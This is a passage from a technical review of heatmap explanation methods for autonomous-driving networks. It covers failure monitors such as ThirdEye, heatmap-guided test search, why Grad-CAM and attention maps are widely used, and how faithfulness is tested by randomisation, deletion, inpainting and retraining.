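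References suit traffic signs because signs of one type look much alike once software has cropped and resized them. The monitor wouldn't have access to the true type, so it would have to use the reference for the type the network predicted. If the network misclassifies a damaged 30 sign as an 80, an unusual occlusion map could reveal the error. But if the network relies on the same shortcut for every 80 sign, the reference will contain the shortcut too, and the monitor won't flag it. Occlusion maps may also take too long to compute while the vehicle is driving.

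A missed sign has no detection to check, so the monitor in *Did You Miss the Sign?* (2019) starts from the detector's feature maps, which may still be bright where the detector missed a sign. The monitor outlines the bright areas and uses their features to decide whether each one is likely to be a missed sign.

Other monitors use heatmaps to predict driving errors. In *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), a second network learns to predict PilotNet's steering error from its heatmap, and the system alerts the driver when the predicted error is too large. Predictions from heatmaps were better than predictions from camera images. This monitor must be trained on examples of errors, which a developer may not have for rare conditions.

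ThirdEye needs only examples of normal driving. Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, call its heatmaps attention maps, but they use SmoothGrad, which measures how sensitive the steering output is to each pixel and averages the result over 20 noisy copies of the image. ThirdEye then works in four steps:

1. Reduce each heatmap to one score. The options are its average brightness, its change since the previous frame, or how badly an autoencoder reconstructs it. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress and rebuild its inputs, and it usually does worse on unfamiliar ones.
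2. Take the highest or the average score in each window of about one second.
3. Fit a probability distribution to the scores from normal driving, and set the threshold so that 5% of normal windows would exceed it.
4. Raise an alarm when a new window exceeds the threshold.

Stocco and colleagues tested ThirdEye in the Udacity driving simulator with DAVE-2, a lane-keeping network from NVIDIA trained in sunny weather. They recorded 51 laps in rain, snow, fog or darkness, and 20 laps in sunshine with deliberately faulty versions of the network. The car left the road 349 times. For comparison, they ran SelfOracle, which applies an autoencoder to the camera images themselves.

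The change between frames, combined with the highest score per window, was one of ThirdEye's two best settings. It predicted 99% of the failures one to three seconds ahead, and 44% of its alarms were correct. SelfOracle had 86% recall and 31% precision. Their main measure was

$$F_3 = \frac{10PR}{9P+R},$$

where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. ThirdEye averaged 85% and SelfOracle 57%. This measure is lenient towards false alarms: a monitor that catches every failure still scores 81% if seven out of ten alarms are false.

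False alarms would be a serious problem on the road. A monitor that raises a false alarm in 5% of one-second windows would do so every 20 seconds of normal driving, on average. Precision would also be far lower than in the experiment, where failures were common. If only one second in 10,000 came before a failure, a monitor with 99% recall and a 5% false alarm rate would be correct in only about one of every 500 alarms.

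ThirdEye detects heatmaps that differ from those of normal driving, without checking whether the heat is on the right object. This can work even if the heatmaps are unfaithful, as long as they change before a failure. Its recall is therefore not evidence that an engineer could identify the cause of a failure from a heatmap.

### Comparisons with other monitors

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, tested ThirdEye and SelfOracle again on the same three groups of drives, now with 265 failures. Tonella and Stocco had also worked on ThirdEye, so this was not an independent replication. The study also tested two monitors that estimate the driving network's uncertainty. A deep ensemble trains several copies of the network from different random starts and measures how much their steering outputs disagree.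 MC-Dropout runs one network many times with random parts switched off.

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F₃, all drives | F₃, severe conditions | F₃, milder weather | F₃, faulty networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye | 24% | 88% | 66% | 66% | 47% | 84% |
| SelfOracle | 60% | 79% | 75% | 92% | 76% | 57% |
| MC-Dropout, 32 runs | 37% | 92% | 76% | 71% | 67% | 90% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 78% | 94% | 90% | 87% | 89% | 93% |
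| Ensemble of 50 | 96% | 94% | 94% | 100% | 90% | 93% |

ThirdEye now came last overall, although it still clearly beat SelfOracle on the faulty networks. This makes sense, because SelfOracle uses only the camera image, which looks normal on a sunny day even when the network is faulty. ThirdEye was also about 105 times slower than the deep ensembles. An ensemble of five took 2.5 milliseconds per image.

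Grewal and colleagues changed two things that may explain why SelfOracle overtook ThirdEye. They matched the windows to each recording's actual frame rate instead of always using 15 frames, and they tried several thresholds and reported each monitor at its best one. Choosing thresholds on the test data inflates every monitor's scores, so the exact values are uncertain. But the ensembles beat ThirdEye by a large margin, and in these tests a team able to train five networks would have had little reason to choose heatmaps.

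An even simpler baseline uses only what the car already outputs. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, 2026) studied monitors that read a network's internal values, though not its heatmaps. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a monitor ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For a planner called VAD, a monitor using internal values scored 0.868, while one using only the car's own motion, the driving command and the planned path scored 0.924. For a network that draws lane maps, the scores were 0.780 with internal values and 0.825 with outputs alone. A heatmap monitor should beat this kind of baseline before anyone credits the heatmaps with its success.

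Monitors are easier to compare when they all have the same false alarm rate. *EvoEye* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for a monitor that combines signals from the modules of Apollo, Baidu's driving system. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the monitor's detection rate for risky frames was 37.8 percentage points higher than the best alternative's in one of two simulated settings and 29.8 points higher in the other.

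### Using heatmaps to search for failures

Heatmaps can also help engineers decide which tests to run. Chen, Biagiola and colleagues (2025), in *XMutant*, used them to find roads on which the same lane-keeping network, DAVE-2, would fail. They generated 60 random roads in the Udacity simulator and discarded five on which the car failed immediately. Each remaining road had 12 control points that determined its shape. XMutant repeats these steps:

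1. Drive the road and compute a heatmap for every camera frame.
2. Measure how much the heatmap changes between frames, and average this over each section of road.
3. Pick a control point at random, favouring sections where the heatmap changed most.
4. Move the point sideways by half the road's width, and drive the new road.

The change between consecutive heatmaps $H_{t-1}$ and $H_t$, each with $N$ pixels, is

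$$D_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\big|H_t(i,j)-H_{t-1}(i,j)\big|.$$

This is ThirdEye's idea with absolute values, which stop brightening in one part of the image from cancelling out dimming in another.

Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that uses only positive gradients, gave the best results. After 15 rounds, the car had left the road on up to 95% of the 55 roads, compared with 65% when the control points were chosen at random. After 30 rounds the figures were 95% and 84%, so the heatmaps mainly made the search faster. Computing them added little time because running the simulator took much longer.

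The heatmaps helped to choose where to change the road but not how. Chen and colleagues tried moving the control point towards the side with more heat, towards the side with less, and in a random direction, and found no significant benefit from using the heatmap to choose the direction. They compared XMutant only with random selection. Another useful comparison would be to choose the sections where the steering was most erratic, which requires no heatmaps.

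Stocco and colleagues describe a related method by Fahmy and colleagues for a network that estimates where a driver is looking. The method groups failure-causing images by the similarity of their heatmaps to support retraining. A later version passes the images it identifies to a test generator.

A poor heatmap does less harm in a search than in a pass-or-fail test. If XMutant picks an unhelpful section of road, the engineer loses some simulation time, but a car that leaves the road in the simulator has failed whether or not the heatmap was accurate. These failures can't be used to estimate how often the car would fail in service, because the search looks for difficult roads. If the search finds no failures, the reason may be that the heatmaps directed it to the wrong sections of road.

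### Measuring the test's own false alarms and misses

To measure how often a box test is wrong, an engineer needs detections whose right answer is known from another source. One way to get them is to train some stop-sign detectors on ordinary images and others on images in which every sign stands beside a white line. The engineer then confirms which detections depend on the line by removing it from new images or photographing signs without one. The faulty networks in the ThirdEye experiments served a similar purpose, although their faults were not shortcuts of this kind.

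Suppose 1,000 correct detections include 50 that depend on the white line. The box test fails 40 of these 50, and also fails 95 of the other 950:

| | Depends on the line | Does not depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Test fails | 40 | 95 |
| Test passes | 10 | 855 |

The test misses 10 of the 50 shortcuts, or 20%, and raises false alarms on 95 of the 950 sound detections, or 10%. Of the 135 detections it fails, only 40, about 30%, are shortcuts. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 would reduce the false alarms but might miss more shortcuts. The engineer should choose the threshold on one set of detectors and signs and measure the error rates on another, to avoid the problem in Grewal and colleagues' comparison.

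The planted faults should include shortcuts on the sign itself, such as its colour. A box test that detects nearly every white line may detect none of these, and averaging the results for both kinds of fault would hide the difference. The engineer should also report results by distance, because the heatmap's coarse cells may make the test useless for distant signs, which look small in the image.

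If the test decides whether to accept a whole detector, its miss rate has to be estimated from a sample of detectors. Suppose an engineer trains 20 detectors with planted shortcuts and the test rejects all of them. The true miss rate for similar detectors could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence, because a test that missed 14% of them would still reject all 20 about 5% of the time.

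## Why are Grad-CAM and attention maps used so widely?

Grad-CAM and attention maps are common in driving research even though their reliability is uncertain. This is probably partly because producing a heatmap takes very little work, while measuring how often a heatmap test is wrong requires training detectors with planted faults. It is hard to say exactly how common the methods are, because the available counts cover research papers and the interview studies with practitioners are small.

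### Counting the methods in 84 papers

Kuznietsov and colleagues searched three databases in September 2023 for papers whose title, keywords or abstract mentioned explanation or interpretation, automated driving, and safety or trust. They kept 84 papers and sorted them into five categories. The table below shows how many papers are in each category and how many of those the review links by name to Grad-CAM or to SHAP. SHAP gives each input feature a share of the prediction by averaging how much the prediction changes when that feature is added to different combinations of the others.

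| Category | Source of the explanation | Papers | Grad-CAM | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable design | a model simple enough to follow, such as a decision tree | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Surrogate models | a simpler model that imitates the network | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Monitoring | an interpretable model that checks the network's output | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| Auxiliary explanations | extra information from the network, such as heatmaps | 35 | 5 | 0 |
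| Safety validation | an interpretable search for dangerous traffic situations | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The rows add up to 85, one more than the stated total. About a dozen other papers use weights from attention layers, nearly all for auxiliary explanations. Grad-CAM and attention together therefore account for less than a quarter of the papers.

Their share is much higher within particular tasks. Grad-CAM appears in five of the ten papers that give auxiliary explanations for perception, including the segmentation work on haze and on Indian roads described earlier. For planning and prediction, five of the seven papers with auxiliary explanations use attention.

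The search probably missed a good deal of everyday use, because a paper that presents a new detector with a few Grad-CAM heatmaps may not mention explanation in its abstract. It also missed some well-known work, such as Kim and Canny's steering network and the ThirdEye monitor, and it predates most of the vision-language-action models discussed earlier.

Only seven of the 84 papers included a user study, according to the review's tables. None of the seven is in the auxiliary category, which contains most of the heatmaps. Papers in that category generally present heatmaps as helpful to people without testing whether they are.

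*Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that SHAP, Grad-CAM and attention methods "dominate" model development and verification. Its main aim is to score explanation methods against safety standards. For current practice it relies on two surveys, the one by Kuznietsov and colleagues and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021). The first sorts papers by type of explanation and driving task, and the second by whether the explanation is an image, a text or a set of feature scores. Neither sorts them by stage of development, so Priyadershi and colleagues had to infer it, and they acknowledge that they did not check the original papers. All four work at NVIDIA, but they cite no figures on what its engineers use.

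They also call SHAP the most frequent method in the review by Kuznietsov and colleagues, but the count is three papers for SHAP and seven for Grad-CAM. The error may come from the review's remark that only three works on planning and prediction did not rely on SHAP. That remark is about surrogate models, and even for those, the review's table lists SHAP for only two of six papers.

SHAP and Grad-CAM also tend to be used for different purposes. The three SHAP papers explain models that work from named features instead of pixels. In one, Ponn and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict a camera detector's score from conditions in the surroundings. SHAP then shows how much each condition contributed to a prediction. If the predicted score were 0.6 instead of a typical 0.9, for example, SHAP might attribute 0.2 of the drop to rain and 0.1 to distance.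 This would help an engineer decide which conditions to test, but it would not show which part of the image the detector used.

Exact SHAP values require the model's output for every combination of features. Ten features have 1,024 combinations, which is manageable, but the 196 image patches used by a small transformer have about $10^{59}$. Software therefore has to approximate SHAP values for images, and a heatmap from a single backward pass is much more convenient.

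### What practitioners report

Interview studies suggest that SHAP is common in industry generally, but few of the interviewees build driving systems. For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024), Fresz, Göbels and colleagues interviewed 15 experts between January and March 2024 about AI in many fields. All of them thought transparency was important, which is unsurprising because they were known to work on related topics, but most said explanation methods were not yet part of standard development. Teams that used them tended to pick easy ones, and SHAP was common despite practitioners' doubts about it.

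The experts saw high potential in heatmaps for finding bias in a model but low potential for safety assurance. One heatmap that reveals a detector's reliance on sign poles is valuable even if a hundred others reveal nothing, but an assurance case needs evidence that covers all the conditions in which the detector will be used.

*How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (Habiba, Habib and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 14 practitioners at 11 companies, nine of them German. The practitioners frequently used SHAP and LIME, a method that fits a simple model to a network's outputs around one input. Four worked in the automotive industry, and a fifth for a supplier of AI for autonomous driving. Others worked in areas such as demand forecasting, real estate and insurance, where data often come in tables. This may be why SHAP features so prominently. The researchers found their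 interviewees through personal contacts and referrals, so the answers are a poor guide to how common any method is.

Two more recent studies of the vehicle industry are about requirements. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (2026) draws on 16 interviews from March to June 2025 with people at 13 organisations in Sweden, including a vehicle manufacturer and several suppliers. *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (2026) asked practitioners at Daimler Truck to think aloud while they applied existing techniques for gathering, writing and validating requirements, to see how well these techniques work for explainability. Neither study was designed to count explanation methods, so the evidence that driving engineers favour Grad-CAM comes mostly from published research.

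### Low cost and no retraining

An engineer can apply Grad-CAM to a finished network with one backward pass. D-RISE is far slower, and the original CAM often requires retraining. Retraining is a particular problem in verification, because the heatmap would then describe a different model from the one under test.

Models that are interpretable by design take even more work. Kuznietsov and colleagues note that such models require extensive expert knowledge and, for perception, often a dataset labelled with concepts. For the stop-sign detector, people might have to label the colour, shape and lettering in every training image.

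Grad-CAM can also reduce the amount of labelling needed. In one of the reviewed papers, Yoneda and colleagues trained a network to decide whether an image contained sun glare, then used Grad-CAM to find where the glare was.

But Grad-CAM's low computing requirements don't explain why researchers choose it over other methods that also need little computation. HiResCAM needs about the same amount and is provably faithful for some networks, though not for most driving detectors. Draelos and Carin published it about three years before Kuznietsov and colleagues searched the literature for their review, which does not mention it. If researchers chose mainly by computation and faithfulness, HiResCAM would probably appear in at least a few of the 84 papers.

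Attention maps require almost no extra computation in a transformer, which computes the attention weights anyway. Kuznietsov and colleagues also found many papers that add an attention layer to a recurrent network. Researchers have to train that layer, so the map takes some extra computation, and they may add the layer partly to get an explanation. As more driving models use transformers, attention maps become more widely available, whether or not anyone has judged them to be good explanations.

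Grad-CAM may benefit less from this change. Priyadershi and colleagues considered it inapplicable to the architecture of the vision-language-action model they tested, so they scored it without running it. The token-grid version of Grad-CAM described earlier might work on parts of such a model, but using it would require more decisions than applying Grad-CAM to a convolutional classifier. Developers also get another explanation, the model's written reasons, with no extra effort.

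### Explanations that look like the road

Heatmaps suit camera images because an engineer can recognise the highlighted object at a glance. This may be one reason Kuznietsov and colleagues found much less work on explaining models that use lidar or combined sensors than on explaining camera-based models, even though most leading perception systems use lidar.

Grad-CAM is also widely used because driving researchers processed camera images with convolutional networks and could adopt the explanation methods developed for them. Atakishiyev and colleagues trace visual explanations in driving back to these methods, which include CAM and Grad-CAM. For lidar, researchers had to adapt the methods or develop new ones.

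Grad-CAM may also have an advantage over HiResCAM because of how its heatmaps look. A researcher choosing a paper's figures by eye could easily prefer the less faithful heatmap, as the online workers in Draelos and Carin's experiment often did.

People may find other explanations more convincing than heatmaps. Kuznietsov and colleagues describe a human evaluation by Zhang and colleagues in which people found explanations that marked whole objects more persuasive than those that marked pixels. Adding text increased trust. The dataset for that work included object outlines, which Grad-CAM doesn't need. If researchers still prefer pixel heatmaps, convenience explains this better than readability alone.

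### Ready-made software and undemanding uses

Kuznietsov and colleagues list SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM among the tools that are ready to apply. One of the reviewed papers, by Schorr and colleagues, presents a toolbox with Grad-CAM, its extensions and other heatmaps for classifiers and segmentation networks. Fresz and colleagues found that teams choose easy methods, and ready-made software makes a method easier to use. But programmers are probably also more likely to write software for methods that are already popular.

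Some uses also don't require a heatmap to be faithful to the model. The people Fresz and colleagues interviewed wanted explanations to help them detect errors, but also to satisfy customers and regulators, improve a project's public image, and help other departments understand what a model does. A developer who changes the training data because of a misleading heatmap may notice that the errors remain. But in a presentation, a misleading heatmap can satisfy customers as well as a faithful one, because nobody acts on it in a way that would reveal the mistake.

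### No agreed way to rule a method out

Heatmap methods have no test as widely accepted as the standard benchmarks for detectors. A detector that misses many signs scores badly on those benchmarks, which gives developers a reason to replace it. Kuznietsov and colleagues point out that it is difficult to evaluate whether a heatmap is correct, and they describe most evaluations of auxiliary explanations as cursory.

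They give two examples from driving. Yu and colleagues used attention in a network that predicts whether a situation is risky, but their only evidence that it was useful as an explanation was a single example, with no measurements. Wei and colleagues claimed that an attention mask could make a planner safer and easier to interpret, but did not evaluate either benefit. The attention maps in both papers may be good, but misleading maps could have passed the same evaluations.

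Comparing several explanation methods doesn't show which heatmap to trust. Krishna and colleagues, cited by Habiba and colleagues, interviewed 25 data scientists about cases where explanation methods disagree, then measured the disagreement across datasets and models. If Grad-CAM highlights a stop sign and another method highlights its pole, an engineer can tell that at least one heatmap may be misleading, but needs a separate test, such as painting over the pole, to find out which.

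Written requirements could give teams a reason to reject a method, but Habiba and colleagues conclude that industry has no standard framework for handling explainability needs. A team that has never specified how accurate its heatmaps must be cannot show that Grad-CAM is not accurate enough. Fresz and colleagues report that practitioners struggle to identify the most suitable method, because there are so many and it is unclear how to judge them against a team's aims. This difficulty favours whichever method the team already has installed.

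## Do heatmaps show what the model relied on?

Researchers test whether a heatmap shows what the model relied on by changing the network, the image or the training data and checking whether the heatmap and the output respond as they should. These tests can reveal that a heatmap is unfaithful, but no single test can prove that it is faithful.

### Randomising the weights

A network's weights hold everything it has learned. If someone replaces them with random numbers and the heatmap stays the same, the heatmap can't describe what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built two tests for image classifiers on this idea:

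- **Random weights.** They randomised the network layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared the heatmap after each step with the original. In another version they randomised one layer and left the rest alone.
- **Random labels.** They shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network can't have learned any real link between images and labels, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a properly trained one.

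Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test. Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM. Their heatmaps hardly changed even when every layer was random, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients as the image fades in from a blank one, gave a mixed result. The object's outline remained visible after randomisation, but the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original.

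Grad-CAM passed, but on a measure called structural similarity, its heatmaps for the largest classifier stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. This may be because the measure compared windows 5 pixels wide, and an enlarged Grad-CAM heatmap is smooth at that scale whatever the weights are.

Grad-CAM was one of the methods that passed the randomisation tests in Adebayo and colleagues' study, but driving papers don't always report the study accurately. Patapati and colleagues name Grad-CAM as a typical explanation method, then cite the study as showing that "many saliency maps are unchanged" by randomisation. They conclude that highlighted pixels don't reliably reflect a model's decision cues. Adebayo and colleagues, however, call their work a step towards better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

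The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes passing the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. A program that used the weights to seed a pattern of random dots would pass, because new weights would give new dots. The test can also miss Grad-CAM's averaging fault, because a heatmap can change with the weights and still highlight a cell that lowered the score.

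Failing the test isn't always conclusive either. If an image shows one object on a plain background, a trained network and a random one may both produce heatmaps that outline it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore combined several objects in each image and trained networks to label the image by only one of them. Guided Backprop passed this version. The trained network's heatmap covered the object that decided the label, and the random network's heatmap looked clearly different. Street scenes also contain many objects, so they are closer to these images than to photographs of a single object.

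The result can also depend on the network. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) randomised three detectors in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* and tested Guided Backprop, integrated gradients and smoothed versions of both. The choice of detector mattered more than the choice of method. All four methods responded well on EfficientDet-D0, a fairly modern detector. On Faster R-CNN, randomisation turned the Guided Backprop heatmaps into checkerboards. The paper calls this a failure in one place and a pass in another. The test used only 15 images and did not include Grad-CAM. An engineer who wants to use Grad-CAM on a stop-sign detector should therefore run the test on that detector. This takes little time because it needs no new training.

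### Deleting and inserting pixels

A deletion test checks whether the heatmap marks the right pixels. The engineer ranks the pixels by heat, blacks out the hottest ones, and runs the network again. The engineer repeats this with more and more pixels and records the score each time. If the heatmap is faithful, the score should fall quickly. With scores $f_0, f_1, \dots, f_n$ after equal steps, the area under the curve is

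$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{f_{t-1}+f_t}{2}.$$

Suppose a detector gives a stop sign a score of 0.9, and an engineer removes a quarter of the pixels at a time. If the pixels the heatmap ranks highest go first, the scores are 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0, so $D$ is 0.21. If the pixels go in random order, the scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so $D$ is 0.49, which is worse because it is higher.

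An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the hottest pixels first, so a larger area under the score curve is better. It can disagree with a deletion test for good reason, because deletion tests whether the highlighted pixels were necessary and insertion tests whether they were sufficient. Suppose the detector can recognise a stop sign from either the sign or its pole. Deleting the sign barely lowers the score because the pole is still there, but inserting the sign alone restores the score.

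Neither area means much without a comparison. *AgroVisNet* (2026) tested Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on a classifier of plant diseases. The Grad-CAM heatmaps became nearly uniform when the researchers randomised the network, so they passed that test. In the insertion test, the two methods scored 0.932 and 0.925, only slightly above the 0.902 scored by restoring pixels in random order.

*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) sets a stricter rule. A heatmap counts as an explanation only if deleting what it highlights changes the model's score more than deleting the best trivial alternative, and the uncertainty interval for the difference excludes zero. The alternatives include random regions, the centre of the image, and its edges. In driving, the centre would be a strong baseline because the road ahead usually lies there. A heatmap that does no better than the centre gives an engineer no new information.

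### Deletion tests on driving networks

Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of End-to-End Driving Model Explanations for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested three end-to-end networks on 500 two-frame clips. The networks predict which of three actions are available: accelerating, steering left and steering right. Of the four explanation methods, three rate individual pixels, and the fourth rates whole objects, such as vehicles, lanes and traffic lights, by masking each object's box and measuring how much the prediction changes.

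To compare the methods fairly, Zhang and colleagues masked equal areas of the image, most important parts first. They then measured how similar the new predictions were to the original ones, using the F1 score. Labelled objects never covered more than 60% of an image, so they added up the similarity from 1% to 60% masked. The maximum is therefore about 59, and lower values are better:

| Network | Whole objects | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients | Plain gradients |
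|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN-18 | 30.94 | 41.10 | 32.01 | 44.27 |
| LRCN-50 | 40.01 | 47.30 | 42.18 | 46.37 |
| 3D-CNN | 33.41 | 38.64 | 38.97 | 39.37 |

On LRCN-18, the average similarity was about 0.52 with whole objects and 0.70 with Grad-CAM. Whole objects ranked first on all three networks, though integrated gradients was close behind on two of them. Grad-CAM was the best of the pixel methods on one network and the worst on another. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) also finds that the faithfulness of CAM methods varies across networks and settings.

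The comparison favours the object method. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method and the test both measure an object's importance by masking it. They also didn't report results for masking the objects in random order. Hiding vehicles and lanes in any order would probably change a driving network's predictions, so this control would show how much the ranking contributed.

*Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (Florez-Zela, 2026) applied deletion to 300 pedestrians from each of two driving datasets, PIE and JAAD, using the same YOLOv8s detector throughout. The average area was 0.112 for D-RISE and 0.350 for EigenCAM, which displays the strongest overall pattern in a layer's feature maps. EigenCAM uses no gradients and ignores which class or box the engineer wants to explain, so this is not a result about Grad-CAM. D-RISE also had the same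 advantage as the object method because it too relies on masking.

More usefully, the study found that the scores depended heavily on how strong the detection was to begin with. The correlation between the deletion area and the initial response was 0.76 for D-RISE. In the earlier example, if the stop sign had started at 0.3 instead of 0.9 and every other score had also been a third as large, the random order would have had an area of 0.16, which is lower, and therefore better, than the 0.21 of the good heatmap on the strong detection. On JAAD, the average area was 0.039 for the least confident third of detections and 0.161 for the most confident third. A reader who ignored initial confidence could wrongly conclude that heatmaps are most faithful for the pedestrians the detector nearly missed.

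Florez-Zela found that dividing by the initial response gave unstable results when that response was very weak, so the study compared detections of similar strength instead. Among medium-strength detections, the D-RISE areas were still 0.034 to 0.048 higher on PIE than on JAAD, a large difference relative to the overall average of 0.112. The same detector and explanation method can therefore score differently on different roads, and Florez-Zela recommends checking explanations separately for each operating domain. The absolute values are harder to use, partly because the paper gives both 30% and 50% as the largest share of pixels removed.

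Attention maps have gone through similar tests. In *EIVE*, Xiang, Li and Dai (2026) follow one candidate object through several layers of a transformer detector and combine its cross-attention maps. They report that the combined maps matched or outperformed gradient and masking methods on standard measures, including on street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. This is some evidence in favour of attention, but it applies to maps that software has selected and merged, not to the raw weights of a single layer.

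### Images unlike any road scene

Deletion has the same drawback as the masks in D-RISE. A camera never records a street with thousands of scattered black pixels, so part of the fall in the score may come from the strangeness of the image. The mask can also add a recognizable shape, since a black patch with eight sides still has the outline of a stop sign and a dark rectangle on the road might look like a vehicle.

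The scores therefore depend on what replaces the deleted pixels, how large the deleted regions are, and the order in which they are deleted. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) found that such measures gave conflicting results on brain scans. They trained one tumour classifier normally and another with a penalty that encourages consistent Grad-CAM heatmaps. The penalty raised the share of heat inside the tumour from 11% to 18%. The insertion score improved from 0.73 to 0.78, the deletion score worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and a third measure, which removes whole regions, stayed at 0.57. These changes are small compared with the variation between groups of patients, so they may partly be noise. But placing more heat inside the tumour didn't consistently improve faithfulness, so a better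 result on a box test may not mean that a heatmap is more faithful.

NVIDIA's engineers used a gentler change than deletion. For *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning*, they moved the highlighted objects sideways and measured how PilotNet's steering changed:

1. Select the pixels whose heat exceeds a threshold, and widen the selection by 30 pixels.
2. Shift only the selected pixels, and record the steering output.
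3. Shift only the other pixels, and record the output again.
4. Shift the whole image for comparison.

The researchers shifted the highlighted regions, the background or the whole image in 200 images and took the median change in steering. Shifting the highlighted regions changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image, and the change grew in proportion to the shift. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect. The exact sizes of these changes appear only in a graph.

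A strength of the test is that the engineers could predict the direction of the steering change, because a network that follows lane markings should steer to the side they move to. A black patch allows no such prediction. But the widened selection includes a lot of background. A lane line 10 pixels wide becomes a band of 70 pixels, and the engineers chose the extra width by experiment. They also didn't compare the heatmap with a simple alternative, such as shifting every strong edge in the lower half of the image. The result supports the claim that the highlighted regions together controlled most of the steering. It doesn't show that each highlighted object mattered, and a median over 200 images can hide frames in which the heatmap was wrong. PilotNet's heatmaps also come from averaged feature maps, so the result doesn't show whether Grad-CAM is reliable.

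### Removing objects realistically

Image-based tests don't have to use black patches, because inpainting software can remove a pedestrian and fill the gap with plausible road. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied inpainting to real camera frames and compared the paths that six driving networks planned with and without the pedestrian.

They also checked the edits with a separate detector, which found the pedestrian in all the original images and in 8.5% of the edited ones. To see whether the inpainting itself affected the networks, they pasted inpainted patches onto empty road. This had 5% to 17% of the effect of removing a pedestrian. The edits were therefore imperfect, but most of the measured change came from the pedestrian's absence.

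Removing the pedestrian often changed the planned path only slightly. Yang and colleagues looked at 787 cases in which the path planned without the pedestrian would have come within a metre of that person. Putting the pedestrian back led to clear avoidance in only 15 of them, or 1.9%. The networks were planning from recorded images, not driving, so this doesn't show how often they would hit someone. But if a Grad-CAM heatmap for the planned path is bright on the pedestrian, and the path moves by only 3 centimetres when the pedestrian is removed, the heatmap probably exaggerates the pedestrian's role, unless something else in the scene, such as a stopped car, would have kept the path the same.

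Yang and colleagues tested the networks, not their heatmaps. An engineer could use the same edits to test a heatmap by removing the object that is brightest in it from each scene, then comparing the change in the path with the change from removing only a dim object of similar size and distance. If the heatmap shows what the network relied on, removing the brightest object should usually change the path more.

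Realistic edits can also fail. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) shows examples in which the editing software added implausible content or changed an object irrelevant to the driving, such as a pedestrian on a pavement away from the car's path. In another example, it added a clear stop sign, but the planned path became only slightly shorter. The planner may have ignored a sign it should obey, or it may not have recognised the artificial one. Running a separate detector on the edited image, as Yang and colleagues did, helps to distinguish these explanations.

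A simulator avoids most editing errors because it can render the same scene with and without an object, including its shadow and reflections. But a network trained on real images may behave differently on rendered ones. Yang and colleagues had the reverse problem with SimLingo, a network trained in simulation. On real images, it moved towards pedestrians more often than away from them, and they attribute this partly to the difference between simulated and real scenes.

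### Retraining without the highlighted pixels

Another way to deal with the strange images is to retrain the network on them, as Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019. The researcher computes heatmaps for all the training and test images, removes the hottest pixels from each image, and trains a new network on the altered images. Because this network was trained on images with gaps, a fall in accuracy means that the removed pixels contained information it needed. For comparison, the researcher also trains a network on images with randomly removed pixels. If the heatmap method is useful, removing the hottest pixels should reduce accuracy more than removing random ones.

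The test shows whether the pixels were informative for the task, not whether the original network used them. Suppose every stop sign in the data stands on a pole, and the original detector uses only the sign. A faithful heatmap highlights the sign, and the researcher removes it. The new detector learns to recognise the pole and is just as accurate, so the heatmap scores badly even though it was faithful.

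The opposite error can occur when the heatmap follows the outline of the sign. Removing those pixels leaves an octagonal gap, which the new detector can learn to recognize. Accuracy then stays high even though the removed pixels were informative and the original detector used them.

Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Comparing three heatmap methods and a random control at five levels of removal, with three training runs for each combination, requires training 60 networks. That may be reasonable for a researcher comparing methods in general, but it is a poor fit for verification because the results describe 60 new detectors, not the one that will go into the car.

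### Networks with a known cue

The tests described so far are indirect because nobody knows what the network used. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a network so that they do know. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* also uses its multi-object images for this purpose. One network learned to label each image by the shape it contains, and another by the digit. Given the same image, a faithful method should highlight the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

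This test is harder to pass than the randomisation test because both networks perform well. A method that highlights anything that looks like an object would produce similar heatmaps for both networks and fail.

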